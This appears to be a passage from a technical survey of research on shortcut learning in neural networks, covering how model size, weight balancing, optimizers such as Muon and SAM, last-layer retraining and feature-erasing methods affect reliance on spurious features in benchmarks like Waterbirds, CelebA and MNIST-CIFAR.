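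Strong weight decay can also preserve the effect of upweighting, by stopping a large model from reaching zero training error. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on CelebA from 0.0001 to 0.1, the worst-group error of large upweighted models fell considerably. But average error rose, and a small model still had the lowest worst-group error. With ordinary training, the stronger penalty did not reduce worst-group error.

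Subsampling can reduce worst-group error even when the model reaches zero training error. It discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On CelebA, this leaves 1,387 images per group, in total 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model trained on all the images with upweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors than smaller ones.

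Removing an example can change the maximum-margin solution, whereas reweighting it does not. Removal also changes how much a model must memorize. Balancing the simulated dataset would leave 600 points, of which the shortcut would misclassify 300 and the averaged core feature only about 95.

Upweighting does not fail all at once as models grow. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the retraining of a network's last layer, where there are often fewer parameters than examples and no classifier fits all the data. They considered two classes of different sizes, with normally distributed features and squared error. If the smaller class makes up a share π of the data, and δ is the number of parameters per example, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

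(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. With a weight of 7 and each class mean 2 standard deviations from the origin, the error formula gives 5.5% for both classes, compared with 9.1% for subsampling, which discards data. As δ approaches 2π, the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond that point no weight makes the errors equal. In this intermediate range, upweighting is better than subsampling, provided the weight accounts for model size.

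### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Upweighting or subsampling groups requires group labels, which are often unavailable. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined this case by training models of many sizes in the ordinary way until they fitted the training data. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of convolutional network and of BERT, a language model. They used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is negation words such as "never", because they are common in contradictions.

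Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the error was about 18 percentage points lower for a ResNet-152 than for a ResNet-18. Size made almost no difference on CelebA or for networks trained from random weights.

This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found for ordinary training, although readers sometimes think the two papers conflict. The improvement also started from low worst-group accuracy. Pham and colleagues list 39% on Waterbirds and 58% on CelebA for ordinary training, compared with 85% and 88% for group DRO, which uses group labels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a larger pretrained network also starts with better features from ImageNet. If these features make the bird easier to recognize, a network that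 uses the bird has to memorize fewer images. That would explain why only pretrained networks improved, but Pham and colleagues left the role of pretraining to future work.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, added a step that balances the classes, such as blond and non-blond, instead of the groups, and so requires only the ordinary labels. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. The three ways to balance classes are to discard examples from the larger class, to draw examples from the smaller class more often (upsampling), and to give those examples more weight (upweighting).

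Upsampling and upweighting both worked early in training on CelebA and CivilComments, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed, sometimes to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues suspect overfitting to the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men, whose images the model sees repeatedly. Discarding data avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds to match the waterbirds also cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds by discarding landbirds until they outnumbered waterbirds two to one, then balancing the rest by upsampling. This reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%.

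With a suitable method of balancing the classes, larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments. Balancing did not always change the effect of size, however. For ResNets on CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by a similar amount at every size.

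Theoretical results also differ by task. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) analysed models like the one for Waterbirds, in which only the final weights are trained, on top of random nonlinear features. The majority and minority have the same distribution of inputs but different rules for the output, each given by a vector of coefficients. In regression, where the output is a number, adding features reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. In simulations of classification, adding features helped the minority when the angle between the two vectors was below 90 degrees and harmed it when the angle was above 90 degrees.

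Suppose the output depends on a core feature with coefficient c and a shortcut with coefficient s, and the shortcut's sign is reversed in the minority. The angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors exceeds 90 degrees when s is larger than c, so increasing model size does harm when the shortcut matters more than the core feature. This setup only loosely resembles real shortcuts, because no single rule is right for both of its groups, whereas in Waterbirds the bird determines the right answer in every group.

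### Regularization and width in regression

The simulations on CelebA suggest that strong regularization reduces reliance on shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that strong regularization can also create this reliance. In their setting, the output is a linear function of the core feature plus noise, and the shortcut is correlated with the core feature but does not affect the output. To measure reliance, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the model's prediction and the original output.

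With more examples than inputs and no regularization, linear regression finds the right coefficients apart from random error, so its expected reliance on the shortcut is zero. Adding a penalty λ on the squared weights creates some reliance, because spreading weight over correlated features reduces the penalty. The table shows the effect for one core feature and one shortcut with a correlation of 0.9, given unlimited data.

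| Penalty λ | Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut | Shortcut weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

As the penalty grows, the weight on the shortcut rises and then falls, and so does Bombari and Mondelli's measure of reliance. They fall only because all the weights shrink, and the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's keeps rising. Bombari and Mondelli also prove, under some conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning for accuracy on data like the training set therefore selects a model that uses the shortcut.

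Their second theorem connects this to overparameterization. A model with very many random nonlinear features makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a larger penalty. Even if the wide model has no penalty of its own, the equivalent one is

(number of inputs / number of examples) · r

where r compares the nonlinear part of the activation function with its linear part. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the equivalent penalty was about 0.05 for tanh units, and the model relied on the shortcut. For a nearly linear activation function it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

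The number of random features does not appear in this formula. The theorem therefore explains why a very wide nonlinear model can rely on a shortcut that unregularized linear regression would ignore, but it does not predict that reliance keeps rising as the model gets wider. It also concerns ordinary training, whereas the strong weight decay in the CelebA experiments helped only in combination with upweighting, where it mainly kept the models from memorizing the minority examples.

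### When size does harm

Increasing model size hurt robustness most where the small model was robust because it couldn't fit the data. When training upweights the blond men, a small model can't memorize them and has to find a rule that works for them, while a large model can meet the same objective by memorizing. This also fits the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw during long training. Ordinary training puts little pressure on a small model to classify the minority group correctly, so size usually changes little there, although CivilComments is an exception.

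Balancing the data by removing examples doesn't depend on a model being unable to fit them, so it keeps working as models grow, as long as it doesn't also remove a rare group. Pretrained models may improve with size, since the larger ones also have better features. To predict what a larger model will do, we therefore need to know its parameter count, how it was trained, how its data was balanced, and whether pretraining makes the core feature easier to use.

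## Gradient descent and Muon: learning features in sequence or all at once

The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, also affects which features a network relies on, because networks trained with different optimizers can learn the same features in different orders. A network trained by gradient descent from small weights learns strong features first and weak ones later. A network trained with Muon, which developers have used for language models such as DeepSeek-V4, learns both at a similar speed.

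### Why gradient descent learns in sequence

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the order in which a network with two layers of weights and no activation function learns features. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its output depends on products of weights, so it does not learn at a steady pace. They assumed squared error and uncorrelated input dimensions with equal variance.

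The matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs alone then determines what the network learns. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each linking one direction in the input to one in the output, with a strength given by the singular value s. Unlike strength in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory of starvation, s depends on the labels.

For one component, let a be the weight from the input direction to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output direction. If the components do not overlap at the start, each one develops separately:

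a′ = b · (s − ab)

b′ = a · (s − ab)

The network has learned the component when ab reaches s. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so almost nothing happens while both are near zero. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows

u′ = 2u · (s − u)

While u is small, it grows like e^(2st), so strong components pull ahead exponentially. Growing from a tiny value ε to within ε of s takes u a time of about (1/s) · log(s/ε), which is roughly proportional to 1/s.

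The loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. On each plateau, the network has learned the strongest components and the rest are still close to zero. The parameters are then near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though moving in some direction would still lower the loss.

Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a network with tanh units, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) conjectures that nonlinear networks also move from saddle to saddle, and proves a version of this for two-layer networks learning one class of functions, under technical assumptions about training.

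### Simple statistics come first

Experiments on ordinary networks show a similar order. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the label. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is what F still reveals to someone who already knows L. The part that the linear classifier explains is

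I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

One task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had caught up with the linear classifier, the linear part made up 80% of I(F; Y). A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%. The linear part then stayed at about the same level until the network fitted every example. If the linear part is a shortcut, more training may therefore add other features without removing it.

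*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* proposes a distributional version of simplicity bias, in which networks learn class averages before finer statistics. Nora Belrose and colleagues tested this on real data in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. As a network trains on the real data, its loss on artificial data that match only the simpler statistics first falls, then rises as the network comes to depend on statistics that the artificial data lack.

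Language models go through similar stages. Biderman and colleagues report that the models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. They also suggest that the underlying bias may be towards patterns that occur unusually often, many of which happen to have simple statistics in natural data.

### How Muon changes the order

A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Muon combines recent gradients into a matrix G, with singular value decomposition G = U S Vᵀ, and uses U Vᵀ as the update. This sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If G has singular values of 10 and 0.1, a step in proportion to G moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates U Vᵀ with a series of matrix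 multiplications.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified form, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and leaves out the averaging over past gradients. In the two-layer linear network, a and b now both grow at a rate of 1 until their product reaches s. Starting from zero,

u = min(t², s)

All components grow at the same rate. Each stops when it reaches its own strength, after a time of √s, so the weakest finish first. The table compares two components, with u starting at 0.001 for gradient descent and at 0 for the spectral rule. Times can be compared only within a row, because the two rules take steps of different sizes.

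| Time to learn | s = 4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, half the component | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| Gradient descent, 99% | 1.61 | 5.75 |
| Spectral gradient descent, half | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Spectral gradient descent, 99% | 1.99 | 0.99 |

When gradient descent has learned 99% of the strong component, it has learned about 2% of the weak one. Under the spectral rule, both components reach 1 at t = 1, so the weak one is fully learned and the strong one is a quarter learned.

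Given enough time, gradient descent and Muon reach the same function in this model. The order in which they learn features can affect the final network only if training stops early or if the network and data allow several solutions.

### The case for even learning

Earlier work had presented Muon's even learning of components as an advantage. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) studied classes of unequal size, where the smallest class supplies the weakest component. It proved that if the smallest class is rare enough and certain other conditions hold, the spectral rule has a lower loss on that class than gradient descent until the spectral rule has fitted the class. The gap grows at least in proportion to time.

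They also tested Muon on data with shortcuts. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the digit 99% of the time, the strongest components of the images corresponded to colour and weaker ones to the digit's shape. Muon was more accurate than two comparison optimizers on images whose colour didn't match the digit, especially early in training. It also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on CelebA, MultiNLI and a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit predicted the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did.

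Adam, a standard optimizer that scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, did about as well as Muon by the end of training on MNIST-CIFAR and CelebA, and better on MultiNLI. Muon's way of equalizing the update was therefore not necessary for the gains. Learning features more evenly could still be what helps, since Dragutinović and colleagues point out that a simplified Adam follows the same path as simplified Muon in a linear network with diagonal weight matrices. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that weighting the loss by group had a stronger effect than Muon, although it requires group labels.

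### A pixel that reveals the digit

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds for every shortcut. They added one lit pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD or Muon and tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

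At the default pixel brightness, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did. With SGD, accuracy on ordinary test images diverged from accuracy on images without the pixel only once the accuracy without the pixel had peaked, while with Muon the gap appeared earlier. By the end of training, when the two features conflicted, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The SGD result remained stable over 100 passes through the data.

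As the pixel became brighter, the ranking reversed, with SGD's best accuracy on images without the pixel falling below Muon's. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel and accuracy was measured on conflicting images. Raising the brightness works like the amplification in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, since it makes the pixel affect the network more without making the pixel more informative.

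So gradient descent does not always prefer the feature with the simplest decision rule. A threshold on one pixel is enough to identify each digit, while the handwritten shape requires a more complex boundary. SGD still favoured the shape when the pixel was faint, because one pixel contributes little to the input compared with the many that make up a digit. This bias towards the feature that dominates the data kept the network from relying on the pixel because the dominant feature happened to be the core one.

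The linear theory explains this only by analogy. With ten labels, the correlation matrix has at most ten components, and each mixes strokes of the digits with the label pixels, so neither the digit nor the pixel has its own component with its own value of s. Dragutinović and colleagues instead assigned each feature a hypothetical strength curve, and these curves reproduced the shape of the measured accuracies. Linear classifiers could decode both features from the last hidden layer throughout training, so the networks differed in how they weighted the features.

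The comparison has two further weaknesses. The brightness results use each network's peak accuracy on images without the shortcut, but someone who has no such images would not know when to stop training to get it. The Muon runs also applied weight decay to the weight matrices, which may have affected the balance between the features.

### Shared structure or memorized pairs

Learning features all at once can also do harm where there is no shortcut. In Dragutinović and colleagues' routing task, a linear network receives one of four numbers from one of seven sources and sends an answer to one of seven outputs. Each source has its own first layer and uses its own four vectors to represent the numbers. Each output has its own last layer, and all the routes share a hidden layer of 64 by 64 weights. The correct answer depends only on the number.

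Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted these perfectly. The SGD network was also correct on the other 35 combinations, while the spectral network mostly failed on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had an effective rank of about four, the number of directions the task requires. The spectral network's effective rank was considerably higher, which indicates that it had memorized the combinations separately.

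A structure shared by many routes receives gradients from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a structure that serves one route. Muon removes this advantage by equalizing the singular values of the weight update, so a solution that memorizes each route can develop as quickly as one that uses what the routes have in common.

A second experiment used a small transformer trained to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. For example, a step of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. When trained with SGD, the transformer learned the missing step almost as well as the step of 2, but when trained with Muon it did not.

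This result is fragile. SGD no longer learned the missing step either when the experiment used cross-entropy loss, layer normalization or the usual fully connected layers, all of which are standard in language models. Adam also failed in the original setup, and SGD is too unstable for training large language models to be a practical alternative to Muon yet. The experiment shows that the order of learning can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect large models trained with Muon to generalize worse.

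### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also makes learning more even across features, although it was designed to find flat regions of the loss. At each step, it temporarily moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, explain how this helps a hard feature. Suppose an easy and a hard feature both support the correct label, with outputs of 4 and 1 and final-layer weights of 2 and 1. The score is 9. If SAM shifts only the final layer, with ρ = 1, the temporary weights are 1.03 and 0.76 and the score is 4.9. This has two effects:

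- The example's training signal becomes about 61 times larger, which counteracts gradient starvation.
- The hard feature's share of the two weights rises from 33% to 42%, and with it the relative size of the step that improves this feature.

The second effect depends on the numbers. If both outputs were 1, the hard feature's share would fall. But in experiments by Springer and colleagues, the hard feature's relative weight rose with ρ. Their dataset had a linear feature and a spiral, each of which predicted the label perfectly. SGD learned the spiral poorly and SAM learned it well. Imposing either effect alone on ordinary training helped, and imposing both matched SAM.

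For image datasets, the table gives the percentage error of a linear classifier trained on balanced data to read each feature from the network's last layer. The "easy" feature is the one that SGD networks represented better.

| Dataset | Easy feature | SGD | SAM | Hard feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9 | 8.7 | Gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird | 11.7 | 7.8 | Background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
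| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | Photograph | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| MNIST with clothing | Digit | 5.8 | 0.3 | Clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM gave equal or lower errors in every case, though the differences for the Waterbirds background and the clothing are small compared with the spread over four runs. In CelebA and Waterbirds, the hard feature is the usual shortcut, so SAM improved the network's representation of the shortcut as well as the core feature. These errors measure what a network represents, not what its predictions rely on.

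### Repeating the hard examples

Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, extended the analysis of SAM to a simplified transformer. If v is the weight on a feature of strength λ, its early growth is approximately

gradient descent: v′ = λ²v²

SAM: v′ = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3) · λ²v

They prove that SAM makes the learning times of different features more equal, and write that it speeds up the complex ones. But according to their formula, SAM slows every feature, and slows the strong ones slightly more. The effect can also be tiny. One example has feature strengths of 4 and 1, a starting weight of 1% of what the weaker feature reaches in the early phase, and a ρ such that 2ρ/√3 is half the starting weight. The weaker feature then takes 16.10 times as long to learn as the stronger one under gradient descent, and 16.07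 times under SAM.

SAM takes a lot of compute for language models, so Gangavarapu and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by changing the data. They briefly trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on 262,000 mathematics problems with answers and recorded the loss on each example at five points. They classified the 38% of examples whose loss stayed higher as hard, and added extra copies of them when fine-tuning larger models. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning with AdamW (Adam with weight decay).

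| Model | No repeats | Hard examples repeated | Random examples repeated | Easy examples repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 26.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3 | 20.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Phi2-2.7B | 56.5 | 58.0 | not reported | not reported |

The gains range from 1.2 to 3.2 points. The controls added the same number of copies, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains for Qwen and Llama. With Muon, repeating the hard examples raised Phi-2's average from 57.2% to 58.0%, so the method can still help when the optimizer already learns more evenly.

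It is less clear whether the gains come from learning neglected features. A high loss may only mean that a problem is difficult and needs more practice, and the experiments did not measure how much the models relied on any shortcut. Each model's reported scores also come from the last-pass checkpoint with the highest benchmark average, which may inflate them.

### When even learning helps

Learning features evenly should reduce shortcut use when the shortcut is the stronger feature in the training data, like colour in Colored MNIST or a bright pixel. When the core feature is stronger, gradient descent already favours it, and learning features evenly gives the shortcut more influence. A developer who can edit a suspected shortcut could vary its strength in the training data and see when the optimizers' ranking changes.

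Weak components can also be peculiarities of single examples or, as in the routing task, of single routes. Muon amplifies these along with any neglected core feature, whereas repeating selected examples strengthens only what those examples contain. Repetition is therefore safer if the examples are well chosen, but a high loss alone isn't enough to tell an example with a neglected feature from one with a wrong label.

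## Recovering features that a trained network ignores

A network may ignore a feature because it never learned to extract it, or because it extracts the feature but gives it too little weight. A new last layer can correct the weight, but a network that never learned to extract the feature needs different training or different data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined whether networks that relied on the background had also learned features of the bird. They trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds with different numbers of birds on mismatched backgrounds. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

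| Training images | Birds on backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained on grey images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's logit for a full image is close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. In a misclassified image, the bird still contributes to the score, but the background contributes more.

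The result also holds with the roles reversed. When the task was to name the background, and the bird always predicted it in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on full images and 92.7% after the researchers removed the birds. So these pretrained networks do not simply favour backgrounds over birds.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues discard this layer after ordinary training, keep the others fixed, and fit a new one by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. A penalty sets many weights to zero, which matters because Waterbirds provides only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 features.

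The next table shows worst-group accuracy before and after this step, for networks with different histories.

| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

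With pretraining, the retrained networks did about as well as group DRO, which scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Retraining lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on each dataset. Worst-group accuracy also rose on text, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

Without pretraining, the Waterbirds score was barely better than guessing, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to the small training set of about 4,800 images. The recovered bird features therefore come largely from ImageNet. CelebA is better evidence that ordinary training on biased data teaches the core feature, because retraining the last layer worked there even when networks started from random weights.

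Some of the gain comes from the balanced images themselves. Fine-tuning all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network on these images alone gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Training on the biased data first and then fitting only the last layer gave about 4 points more on each.

Accuracy also depends on which images are used to retrain the last layer. On CelebA, retraining on a balanced part of the original training set gave 80.7% accuracy. This rose to 89.0% when the blond men were withheld from the first stage and used only to fit the last layer. Memorization would explain the difference. A network that has already memorized the images of blond men has features that identify those particular images, and a new last layer can use these features instead of hair colour.

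### Which training choices improve the features

Last-layer retraining can also test whether methods such as group DRO teach a network better features or only weight the existing ones better. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used it this way in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, comparing several training methods on four image datasets and two text datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained each network's last layer, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%.

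On all six datasets, no method was more than 1 or 2 points ahead of ordinary training. The best group DRO networks generally did not improve with a new last layer, which suggests that their original last layers already weighted the features well. A higher worst-group score therefore doesn't show that a method made a network learn a feature it had previously ignored. The same caution applies to spectral decoupling, because Izmailov and colleagues left this remedy for gradient starvation to future work.

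On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. Strong weight decay had made the last layer rely less on the shortcut without improving the learned features.

Architecture and pretraining had much larger effects. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA, and found that those with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. The best was a ConvNext, a more recent convolutional network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

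A ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features. Training on the dataset improved the features more for satellite photographs, which look little like ImageNet images, than it did for Waterbirds.

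### When the shortcut has no exceptions

These results seem to contradict the experiments on MNIST-CIFAR, in which networks ignored the photographs completely. To compare them, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks from random weights on stacked images. The upper half showed a zero or a one. The lower half, which determined the label, showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a photograph.

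When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions, networks given a new last layer could classify the lower half, even when it was a photograph, almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. With no exceptions, the original networks relied only on the upper digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer still let them classify the lower digits and clothing with high accuracy, but not the photographs.

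Recovering a feature doesn't prove that the network learned it in training, because features learned for one purpose can be useful for another. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on the upper digits alone, then fitting a last layer to classify the lower half. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy on lower digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on photographs. Networks trained on the full stacked images without exceptions did better only on lower digits, where they reached about 99%. So there is no sign that they had learned anything specific about the photographs.

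David Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reports a similar figure for fully connected networks. Yunis combined the middle layers of five networks and trained a linear classifier on them to tell cars from trucks, which it did with 65.1% accuracy. That is no better than the 68.9% that Shah and colleagues reported for a linear classifier on the photographs themselves, so the hidden layers may just have passed on part of the input. Yunis also warns that the figure is probably inflated, because the classifier had nearly as much capacity as the original network.

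Swapping a car for a truck had not changed the network's predictions, and the first layer's weights were consistent with this. Yunis applied a singular value decomposition to these weights and found that the two strongest directions detected the two digits and responded little to the photograph. Networks that used the photographs appeared only after Yunis changed the training.

### Blocking the directions learned first

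Yunis changed it by training a series of networks and forbidding each one to use the directions that the earlier ones had relied on most. After each round, he computed the singular value decomposition of every weight matrix W and took the three input directions with the largest singular values. He collected these directions as the columns of a matrix V, reset the network to random weights, and trained it again on the same data. At every step, he removed the forbidden directions from the gradient:

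∇W ← ∇W · (I − VVᵀ)

Morwani and colleagues retrained a network without the directions an earlier network had used, but they removed those directions only from the input. Yunis later removed them from the weights of every layer.

In the first round, swapping the digits caused nearly 100% errors and swapping the photographs caused almost none. In later rounds, the networks made errors on more than 60% of images with swapped photographs, so they followed the photograph more often than the digit. But they were less accurate on ordinary validation images, and they didn't recognize the photographs well. A linear classifier on their middle layers told cars from trucks with 69.3% accuracy, only slightly better than before.

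The networks still did not learn the photographs after either of two simpler changes: treating each weight matrix as one long list of numbers before removing the old directions, or training with Muon. Muon had raised worst-group accuracy in experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, but their version of MNIST-CIFAR contained exceptions.

The method also did little on a larger task. Yunis trained sets of ten ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and used their combined features to classify CIFAR-100 photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% with forbidden directions and 29.8% for ten networks trained independently. He suspects that the later networks relearned the same features in rearranged form, since perpendicular directions can still carry the same information. Penalizing similar internal representations, rather than forbidding directions, raised accuracy to 35.7%, but a comparable penalty did not improve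 small language models.

If the first feature was the right one, each further round replaces it with something worse. The first network is still available, but nothing in the procedure indicates which round to use. Training accuracy stays near 100% throughout, and validation accuracy favours the digits if the validation images have the same correlation as the training images.

### The feature sieve

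In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) erase easy features from a single network while it trains. They attach a small auxiliary network to one of the main network's intermediate layers and train it to predict the label. Its gradients do not reach the main network, so it can only use features the layer already represents.

At regular intervals, training freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the layers below it until the auxiliary network assigns equal probability to every class. This removes the information it was using. Meanwhile, the main network keeps learning the task, and its later layers have to use other features. The size and position of the auxiliary network determine how complex a feature it can detect and erase.

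In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on MNIST-CIFAR, Tiwari and Shenoy could partly decode the photograph from early layers but not from later ones. The sieve made the photograph easier to decode from the later layers. To test what the predictions depended on, they randomized either the digit or the photograph in the test images. They also chose the sieve's settings in two ways, using validation images with either random digits or random photographs.

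| Validation images favour | Method | Accuracy with random digits | Accuracy with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary training | 58.1% | 100% |
| Photographs | Feature sieve | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Digits | Ordinary training | 49.2% | 100% |
| Digits | Feature sieve | 47.2% | 99.8% |

When the validation images favoured photographs, the sieve completely removed the network's reliance on digits. But the network was right only 62.4% of the time when it had to use the photographs, whereas GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when Shah and colleagues trained it on photographs alone. So erasing an easy feature does not ensure that the network learns the hard one well. The sieve worked much better on coloured digits, where it raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 57.0% to 99.5%.

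The last row shows that the sieve can keep an easy feature that is correct. Training without erasure is one of the available settings, and suitable validation data can lead to that choice. Nobody has to name the shortcut, but in this experiment the validation images supplied the same information, because the shortcut was not linked to the label in them. If both features always agree in the validation images too, validation accuracy gives no reason to keep one over the other, and the sieve may erase the right one.

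Tiwari and Shenoy also tested the sieve without such help on BAR, a set of photographs of human activities. The training photographs have typical backgrounds, such as rocks for climbing, and the test photographs do not. With settings chosen on images like those in training, the sieve reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. Pretraining may account for much of this difference. The sieve started from ImageNet weights, and ordinary training after self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, reached 60.9% in the same comparison.

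### Finding the exceptions from early outputs

Instead of changing the features, one can use what a network learns first to find the exceptions, then give them more influence. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that this is possible for a two-layer network trained with squared error. In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut and random noise, with all the features perpendicular to one another. The network behaves almost like a linear model at first, and the two features contribute to its output in proportion to

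core feature: ‖v_c‖² · n_c/n

shortcut: ‖v_s‖² · (n_same − n_other)/n

Here ‖v_c‖ and ‖v_s‖ are the sizes of the features, and n_c of the n examples are in the class. The shortcut value typical of that class occurs in n_same of its examples and in n_other examples of the other class.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, the shortcut is right 95% of the time and both features have size 1. The core feature contributes 0.5 and the shortcut contributes 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. These add up to 0.95 toward the correct label for majority examples, but only 0.05 for minority examples, because the shortcut counts against them. If the noise is small enough, the outputs form two separate clusters, even though the core feature has the larger effect.

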